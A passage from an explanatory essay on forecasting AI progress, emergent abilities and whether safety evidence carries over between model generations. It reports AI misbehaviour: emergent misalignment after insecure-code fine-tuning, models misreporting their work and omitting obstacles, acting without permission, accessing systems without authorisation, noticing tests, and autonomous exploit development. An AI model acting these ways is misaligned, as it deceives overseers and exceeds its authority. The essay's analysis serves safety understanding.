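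Automation could come early without any runaway effect. Suppose AI replaced every researcher tomorrow and did the work five times as fast. Progress would speed up at once, but it would slow down again if each new improvement was harder to find and the AI didn't get better quickly enough to compensate. People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both automation and the runaway effect. According to a METR note (2026) that shares two authors with the economics paper, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, and others only for fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI is enough to make progress speed up even without growth in human labour or computation.

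Whether that happens depends on the strength of a loop. More capable AI does more research, the research improves the software, and better software makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of each step:

1. One extra point on the ECI raises research productivity by about 9%, judging by how much engineers say AI helps them.
2. Software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so 9% more effort eventually gives about 9% better software.
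3. Software that is 9% better adds about 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.6 points to the ECI.

The extra point leads to another 0.6, which leads to 0.36, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.5 points. The first step would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15%, rather than 9%, for each point to produce at least one more. By this estimate, the feedback was amplifying progress in September 2026 but couldn't sustain an acceleration by itself. The economists call the calculation very rough and note that the 9% has been rising.

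METR's results, published two months later, led Davidson to think that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have produced a great deal of extra research labour. He raised his estimate of the last step only slightly. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should raise it more, because in that case progress became faster without much extra effort. He is still unsure whether the acceleration will sustain itself, and is less confident of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues. Even if it doesn't sustain itself, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

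### What could slow it down

Computation for experiments is the most discussed bottleneck. On the strictest view, AI research can go only as fast as its slowest-growing input, so extra labour achieves nothing unless companies also buy chips faster. Davidson thinks METR's report rules this out, because progress roughly doubled when labour grew faster but computation didn't. His argument holds only if METR is right about what caused the doubling. A shortage of computation could also begin to matter later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computation, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

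AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no computation, the gain would only reach 2 times unless AI improved the other process as well. Some improvements also have limits, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows, so what looks exactly like the start of an explosion could be a temporary spurt.

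Some new methods work only in very large models, so software progress may depend on companies continuing to scale up training. Good data may also run short. According to the METR note, the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of these limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

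### When a trend changes its own causes

People who extend a straight trend line usually assume that whatever produced it will continue. For AI, the trend has come from rapid growth in inputs. The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. METR (2025) described the investment needed to maintain the pace as potentially unsustainable.

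AI progress now affects these inputs. More capable models do some of the researchers' work, and they bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Companies also change how they use their existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But much of the spending depends on investors' expectations, so a few disappointing models could reduce investment and slow progress. A one-off change can also look like a trend. For example, OpenAI's share could grow 100-fold a second time only if it had started at 0.01% or less.

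The example in the table shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Progress is measured in years' worth at the old pace, and every row starts at twice that pace. In the first row, the pace stays at that level. In the second, it doubles after two years' worth of progress, again after another four, and again after another eight. In the third, it doubles after every two years' worth.

| Progress, in years at the old pace | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 21 months | After 2 years |
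|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further feedback | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Each doubling of the pace takes twice as much progress | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Each doubling of the pace takes the same progress | 2 | 4 | 6 | no limit |

After a year, all three rows are identical, so a measurement like METR's couldn't distinguish them. The last row is a stepped hyperbola in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the pace would become infinite after two years, though in reality some input would run out first.

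Grace describes how the size of British warships in the nineteenth century had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for another four decades.

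## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Models can start doing things that earlier ones couldn't do at all, even while progress stays on trend. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI* that people should expect this. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who pointed out that more of the same can produce something different in kind. A single water molecule isn't wet. Uranium, as in the Chicago pile, starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Only a long molecule, such as DNA, can store a genome.

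The change can be gradual. In small bands almost everyone had to hunt or farm, but as populations grew they could gradually support smiths and architects. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any difference in kind that comes from a difference in amount, and "phase transition" only for sharp cases such as uranium. He gives four main examples from machine learning.

| What grew | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
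| Computer storage | Learning from data became a practical way to build AI. | around 1995 |
| Computing power and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods. | around 2015 |
| Language models | Models could do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. | 2020 |
| Length of training | Networks that had only memorised their training examples began to solve new ones. | 2021 |

The last of these, called grokking, is the most abrupt. After 1,000 steps of training on certain mathematical problems, a network solved every training example but almost no new problems. Around step 100,000 it suddenly began to solve new ones, and by step one million it solved nearly all of them.

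Steinhardt notes that the gaps between the four dates are shrinking, so trends may break increasingly often. Pure extrapolation would then undermine itself, because it would predict that trends will break. He admits that four cases are few, that they might be cherry-picked, and that the list probably favours recent events. He therefore judges how common emergence is by looking at other sciences, especially biology, which he thinks is the most like machine learning. Evolution and training both combine simple parts in complicated ways. For example, a gecko can walk up walls only because a great many keratin molecules form tiny bristles on its feet.

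These comparisons make it hard to believe that AI will never change in kind as it grows. But they are a selection of striking cases, and nobody has counted the cases where growth brought no change in kind. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often such changes happen or to predict which abilities will appear. Steinhardt thinks that well-chosen experiments on present systems can still reveal a lot about future ones.

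### Smooth error and sudden skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes how smooth and sudden progress can happen together. According to the paper, a model's overall prediction error follows a scaling law, but particular skills often don't. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where a season's average is much easier to predict than a given day's weather.

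A model can learn arithmetic without visibly changing the loss curve that developers forecast. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of its training text is the answer to a sum, and that the model's probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 80%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.22, but its average loss over all the text falls by only about 0.0003, roughly 1/200 of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

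In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example is a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected the design of the model or its training objective. Google's PaLM then beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times the computation, so the method had not been the obstacle.

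An ability can appear at different sizes in different families of models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while two older models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason. Knowing the size at which one family acquired a skill therefore isn't enough to predict the size at which the next will.

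### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

This treats the tokens as independent, which isn't quite true, but it gives about the right shape. For an answer of ten tokens:

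| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model improves steadily in the middle column. In the last column it seems to have no ability at all, then a little, then nearly complete mastery. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each question has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, and a reader may conclude that it can't do the task.

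Schaeffer and his co-authors used arithmetic tasks and the GPT-3 family to test whether sudden jumps came from how ability was measured. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed cases. Over 92% of those cases were scored all-or-nothing, either by exact match with the right answer or by marking a multiple-choice answer right or wrong. Finally, they created a jump on purpose with a network that rebuilt images. The network improved steadily, but its score leapt when they counted only images rebuilt to within a fixed error.

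This is a convincing account of many of the early examples, though Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't shown that language models can't have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had also considered the scoring explanation. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the models' loss had been improving all along, but they couldn't use this to predict the size at which models would start getting answers right. Steady improvement in loss helps a forecaster only if somebody measures it beforehand and knows how to convert it into a score.

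### When only the whole answer counts

People often need an answer that is entirely correct. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits right goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong token may not run. In such cases the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and a jump in the score is also a jump in what the model can do for people, including those who want to do harm.

In a recent example from computer security, Anthropic regularly has its models attack about a thousand open-source software projects through some 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash at each entry point on a five-level scale, from a basic crash at level 1 to full control over what the program does next at level 5.

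| | Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

The number of partial successes a little more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model to do this and attributes it to general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. The older models may have had some of this ability. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of a takeover at each entry point would have about an even chance of achieving none in 7,000 attempts. But for the people who maintain those ten programs, the ten working attacks matter more than whether an older model could, very rarely, have succeeded.

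In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) call this a step-change over earlier models. They were most worried that Mythos Preview could both turn weaknesses into usable tools and combine those tools into a complete attack. As with tokens, the success rates of the steps multiply, so a five-step attack succeeds 8% of the time if each step works 60% of the time, and 59% of the time if each works 90% of the time.

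Anthropic was testing its own model, but outsiders found something similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen security benchmarks and also found a major advance in building working attacks. These results show that a dangerous ability can jump from one release to the next, but they don't establish that size caused the jump, because the new models differ from their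 predecessors in much more than size.

If a computer can check whether an attack worked, an attacker can keep trying, even with a model that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. The harm then begins when attempts become cheap enough, which may be well before the ability shows up on a benchmark.

### Predicting the score on a particular task

If a smooth quantity lies behind a sudden jump, forecasters can try to extend its curve and convert the result into a score. OpenAI did this successfully for some of GPT-4's programming problems. To see how often the method works, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple trend as the models' loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with size, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear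 curve, or had no trend.

The trends also depended on details that seemed unimportant. Scores on one common-sense test went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, the researchers could reverse which training data looked better by measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text.

The 39% isn't a general success rate for forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if its scores followed an S-shaped curve. A forecaster might still be able to extend such a curve, though they note that this is hard and say that better methods may overcome the problem. But they give good reason not to assume that a task will follow a simple trend just because the loss does.

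Part of the difficulty is that whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on the probability it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model answering a two-choice question gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the rest going to text that is neither choice. It picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 5% and the wrong one 6%. Its probability for the right answer has more than doubled, as one might expect from a scaling law, but it gets the question wrong.

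In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found this effect in five families of models. On a science exam, the probability that models assigned to the right answer was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. This share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with only the listed alternatives, and scoring answers simply as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score, a smoother measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, didn't restore the correlation. The 2023 paper had used the same score to make jumps disappear, so a curve can lose its jump and still be hard to predict.

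Forecasts have improved since then. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple formula when researchers controlled training conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict other models' scores from their earlier results. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, but its error on a single task could be much larger than that average.

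The most striking result so far is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, wanted to forecast scores on tests where small models get almost nothing right and so give no trend to extend. Their solution was to make the test easier by giving the models part of a worked solution. A model that never solves a problem alone may solve it after seeing half the working, and its score rises smoothly as it sees more. In its simplest form, their law is

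accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training computation, H is the share of the solution that the model sees, and the three βs are fitted numbers. Hints can thus stand in for size. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, seeing half the solution would help as much as about 30 times the computation. The researchers fit the law to small models with many levels of hint, then set H to zero to forecast how a large model will do without help. The full version has a floor and a ceiling as well.

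| What they forecast | Error of an ordinary forecast | Error with hints |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score on school maths, from models with at most a thousandth of its computation | 13 points | under 3 points |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's score on competition maths, from the two smallest models in its family | 88 points | 3 points |
| Median over all the model families and tests | 21 points | 4.3 points |

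In the second row, the ordinary forecast was close to 100%, but the true score was 12%. The small models had scored so near zero that almost any curve fitted their scores.

This is strong evidence that some apparently sudden abilities are predictable, but it comes from tests of mathematics and expert knowledge. Van Adrichem and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on safety tests, though they think doing so would be especially worthwhile. In a test of whether a model can attack a computer network, for example, a hint could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. But the method needs a worked solution to every problem, so somebody must already have thought of the dangerous task and know how to do it.

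### Luck in training

The hinted forecasts were much worse when the researchers had only one model of each size. The most accurate version was off by 10.2 points on average with one model per size, but by only 3.3 with several models that were trained alike except for the random numbers that set their starting state and the order of their data. Part of what looks like an effect of size is therefore due to random differences between training runs.

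Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this luck directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually.

Suppose a model's chance of acquiring an ability is 10% at the smallest size, 40% at the next, then 70% and 95%. Over many training runs, the success rate rises steadily with size. But a company that trains one model of each size will probably see something like failure, failure, success, success, and may conclude that the ability appeared suddenly at the third size. A safety team could also be unlucky, because one time in ten the smallest model would already have the ability.

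The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth measure of error, so the scoring objection doesn't explain them. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps and leave others. The addition experiment also had a real threshold. Models with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, no matter how wide they were. Successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, though most models succeeded only at much larger sizes.

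Researchers know less about how much luck matters for the largest models, because training one many times costs too much. Zhao and colleagues instead erased part of an existing language model and retrained it 80 times. Only some of the copies with half a billion parameters relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, but all of those with 1.5 billion did. Larger models may therefore learn any given skill more consistently, although chance could still affect whether they learn the skills they are barely capable of learning.

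Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a mechanism for some of these jumps. Language models have components called attention heads, which select the earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. In simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the ability appeared abruptly when several heads began selecting the right words. This happened at random points in training, but earlier on average in larger models. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

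If an ability needs a certain mechanism, researchers may be able to watch for it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when a model in a given training run will acquire induction heads, which let it copy patterns from earlier in a text. The forecasts use an internal sign that appears before the ability does, and they gave no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had prevented from acquiring it. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Researchers can also get a warning by training a small model specifically on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, this method can predict whether an ability will have appeared in models with up to four times as much computation. Both methods require a researcher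 to know which ability to look for.

### Why a good average isn't enough

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. The paper also shows that careful tuning reveals scaling laws in models as small as 4 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues couldn't find a reliable law with 16 combinations of training settings per model size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Developers can therefore forecast the loss of their next model and look up what other models with that loss can do, unless the next model is the best so far and no other model has reached that loss.

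A forecaster can predict roughly how many new abilities a model will gain without knowing which ones. If there are 100 harmful abilities that the next model might gain, each with an independent 5% chance, about five will probably appear, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Yet the best prediction for each ability is that it won't appear, and the forecaster can't tell which of those predictions will be wrong.

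A forecast of average performance may be enough for an investor, because a model that is better at most things will probably sell. People responsible for safety have to worry about the few abilities that could do great harm, and they can learn little about those from even a good forecast of the average. Surprises can also be reassuring, since an ability that people fear may not appear at the model size where they expected it. But as the test of word meanings showed, the absence of an ability in one model is weak evidence that a larger model will lack it too.

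Forecasters can now try to predict a named ability by giving small models hints, training them on the task, or looking for an internal precursor. These methods require knowing which ability to look for. Ganguli and colleagues warned that developers may not know most of what a finished model can do, because some abilities show up only when a user happens to give it the right input.

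## Whether evidence of safety carries over to later systems

Most fears about AI concern future models, which developers can't test yet. The case for expecting safety results from one generation to largely hold for the next starts from gradual change. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, a flaw should appear while it is still small, in a system too weak to do much damage. Developers can then correct their methods before building the next generation.

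Christiano thinks people can learn about alignment from weaker systems, but he sees limits to this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he notes that nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it goes ahead. He also thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, or possibly months. Even if progress comes in many small steps, there may be little time to learn from each one.

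Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem pretty well aligned, but doesn't expect this to continue by itself. People can still check most of what today's models do, and it is harder to supervise systems that are smarter than their supervisors.

### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly relies on the assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. It does not assume that they rise smoothly over time. If AI took over AI research, research effort could grow enormously within months, and capabilities with it, without violating the assumption.

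This assumption means the company doesn't have to plan for arbitrarily powerful systems. It can prepare for what might happen in the next few steps, test its safeguards, and repeat. If AI went in one step from chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues think people would very likely have missed some major problem.

Surprises are acceptable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly starts to succeed occasionally at a dangerous task is less worrying than one that suddenly succeeds every time, because the worst harms require complex plans in which many steps have to work. A jump in a single skill also matters less if the model still lacks the other skills such a plan requires.

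Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in the research on emergent abilities where a model went from chance to more than 90% correct in one step. In the two cases they describe, the model used roughly ten times as much computation as the one before it. On most tasks with a reported jump, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. They concede that a new technique discovered outside the company that developed a model could abruptly improve it when it is already in wide use, giving people access to abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

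This is reasonable evidence that capabilities won't usually leap ahead of preparations. But safety also depends on what a model tends to do with its capabilities, and approximate continuity doesn't cover that. Soares's sharp left turn, for example, could happen while capabilities improve smoothly, if good behaviour stopped carrying over at some point.

### How a safety margin runs out

Companies rely on AI changing gradually when they decide how often to test it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that triggered a warning and the level that could be dangerous. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective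 computation and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

To see how large a margin needs to be, suppose capability rises by v points a month, tests take place every i months, and new safeguards take r months to prepare after a warning. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, so nobody notices the problem until the next. The warning level therefore has to be at least

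m = v · (i + r)

points below the danger threshold. If capability rises by one point a month, and i and r are both three months, the margin has to be six points.

Now suppose progress doubles to two points a month. The model gains the six points in three months, so it reaches the danger threshold on the day of the first test that gives a warning. The safeguards are in place three months later, when the model is six points past the threshold.

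| | Pace, in points a month | Margin needed | Margin available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Pace doubles | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Pace doubles, with a test after every 3 points | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| As above, and safeguards take half as long | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Testing after a fixed amount of progress solves only part of the problem, because the company still needs time to act on the result. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI for safety work too, so that it speeds up along with AI development. The last row of the table shows the effect this would have. With AI's help, the company might well write and test a filter twice as fast, but outside experts may still need several weeks to examine a model. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which makes this a practical problem.

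A company can also preserve its margin by pausing training. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal security tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. However, its margin before the pause had been too narrow to prevent the incident.

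Shah and colleagues say that less predictable progress requires wider margins. If progress in the example could be as fast as three points a month, the company needs a margin of 18 points and must prepare expensive safeguards for many models that turn out to be harmless. They think no company could afford adequate protection if progress were completely unpredictable. Unpredictability therefore makes safety more expensive even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

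### After ten safe generations

A simpler argument for reassurance is that companies have released many generations of models without a catastrophe, so the next will probably be fine too. Laplace's rule of succession turns this into a number. Suppose that every generation has the same unknown chance r of being unsafe, and that all values of r from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. The chance that ten generations in a row are safe is

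∫₀¹ (1 − r)¹⁰ dr = 1/11,

and the chance that eleven are safe is 1/12. If the first ten were safe, the chance that the eleventh will be safe is therefore (1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it is unsafe. By the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next ten is unsafe is 10/21, or 48%.

Neither figure is very reassuring, though both depend on the starting assumption. Another standard assumption, which puts more weight on values of r near 0 and 1, gives a 1 in 22 chance that the eleventh generation is unsafe. The original rule gives 1 in 52 if we count 50 separate releases instead of ten generations.

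A more serious problem is that the rule gives every generation the same risk. AI models become more capable over time, and if danger begins at a certain level of capability, ten safe models below that level are only weak evidence about the first model above it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no such level exists, and that if it does exist, the first generation to reach it is equally likely to be any of the first 20. At the start, each of those generations has a 2.5% chance of being the first dangerous one. Ten safe generations rule out half of those possibilities, so the chance for the eleventh rises to 0.025 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 3.3%.

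| Safe generations so far | Next one unsafe, by Laplace's rule | Next one reaches the dangerous level | Any later one reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 2.9% | 43% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 20% |

If AI would become dangerous only past some threshold, each safe generation makes it less likely that danger will ever come but more likely that the next generation will be dangerous. So it can be reasonable both to take comfort from the safety record and to grow more nervous about the next model. The percentages are invented, but the risk from the next model would rise this way whenever people know roughly how far away the threshold could be and think each remaining generation is equally likely to reach it.

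Alexander makes a similar point in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). A patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that it might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then at 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that if something will happen eventually, saying that it might happen now is not a failed prediction.

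How much credibility the doctor should lose depends on how strong the warnings were. Suppose the patient at first thinks the doctor and a colleague who calls the drug harmless are equally likely to be right. If the doctor gave each of the three doses a 5% chance of doing harm, the chance of three harmless results was 86%, and the patient should still give the doctor a 46% chance of being right. If the doctor gave each dose a 50% chance of doing harm, the chance of three harmless results was 12.5%, and the patient should give the doctor an 11% chance of being right. Similarly, people who said that a particular model would probably cause a disaster have lost credibility, while those who thought there was a small chance of one have lost very little.

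Alexander's argument answers a bad objection to cautious warnings, but it doesn't show that the drug is dangerous. If the drug is harmless, the doctor could repeat the same warning forever. The doctor can avoid this by saying in advance at what dose they would change their mind.

A good doctor would also look for mild symptoms. A patient who feels well on 500 mg of a drug has some evidence about 1,000 mg if the drug's harm increases gradually with the dose, but hardly any if the drug causes no symptoms until the liver fails. AI has already shown some warning signs. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Researchers can learn more about the next model from such incidents than from the absence of a catastrophe.

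### A small change in training

A 2025 experiment showed that similar AI systems may behave differently, contrary to what the gradual-change argument would predict. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code had security holes that the user wasn't told about. The new model wrote insecure code, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

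When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers generally found the real results highly surprising. The survey didn't ask anyone to forecast how often the model would misbehave, so it is only a rough measure of how well they could have predicted the misbehavior. But the fine-tuned model was no more capable than GPT-4o, so even a perfect forecast of its capabilities would not have warned anyone of this.

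The follow-up research fits the optimistic account better. Within months, researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that they had found patterns inside the model linked to the bad behaviour, and that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore alignment. The problem appeared in a model that couldn't do much harm, and researchers soon had a partial explanation and a remedy. They could study and fix the problem only because somebody had asked the model questions unrelated to its new training.

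### OpenAI's models in 2026

Behaviour also got worse from one model to the next in ordinary development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, it said it would not release the new model. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

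People on both sides can cite this case. OpenAI found the problem in testing and kept the model from the public, which is how gradual correction is supposed to work. But the good results for GPT-6 Astra had not carried over to a model with nearly the same name less than a month later. Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. If the persistence caused some of that behaviour, the improvement in capability itself made the model less safe.

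The correction also depended on OpenAI choosing to make it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. This is the weakness Christiano pointed out, since a developer under more commercial pressure could see the same test results and release the model anyway.

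OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to the company's safety report, as summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Mowshowitz thinks equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models present a harder challenge and the tests become more misleading over time. The new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which gives this view some support, but the scores themselves don't show a decline.

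Individual safeguards can disappear between generations too. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused one class of dangerous requests when testers switched off its separate filters. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with all their safeguards refused throughout, so the filters compensated for the missing refusals, but nobody would have known about the problem without testing the new model separately.

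There have also been clear improvements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its staff's work. The model received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in tests of web browsing and office work. But earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories that OpenAI tested, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

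| Change of model | Change in measured alignment |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Worse in most categories |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | About half as many serious flags |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse in two areas, and OpenAI did not release it |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar on most tests, but more likely to omit obstacles |

The comparisons used different tests and all come from one company, so we can't combine them into a trend line. But they show that alignment has not improved steadily from model to model. A forecaster who saw only the second row might have expected the next model to be even better aligned.

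Halving the rate of bad behaviour doesn't necessarily halve the harm. If people give the new model three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by half, and a more capable model may do more damage in each one. The rarer a behaviour is, the harder it is to rule out. If testers never see a failure in 54,000 tasks, they can be about 95% confident that it happens less than once in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, it would still happen about a thousand times in 18 million tasks.

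### Predictions made in advance

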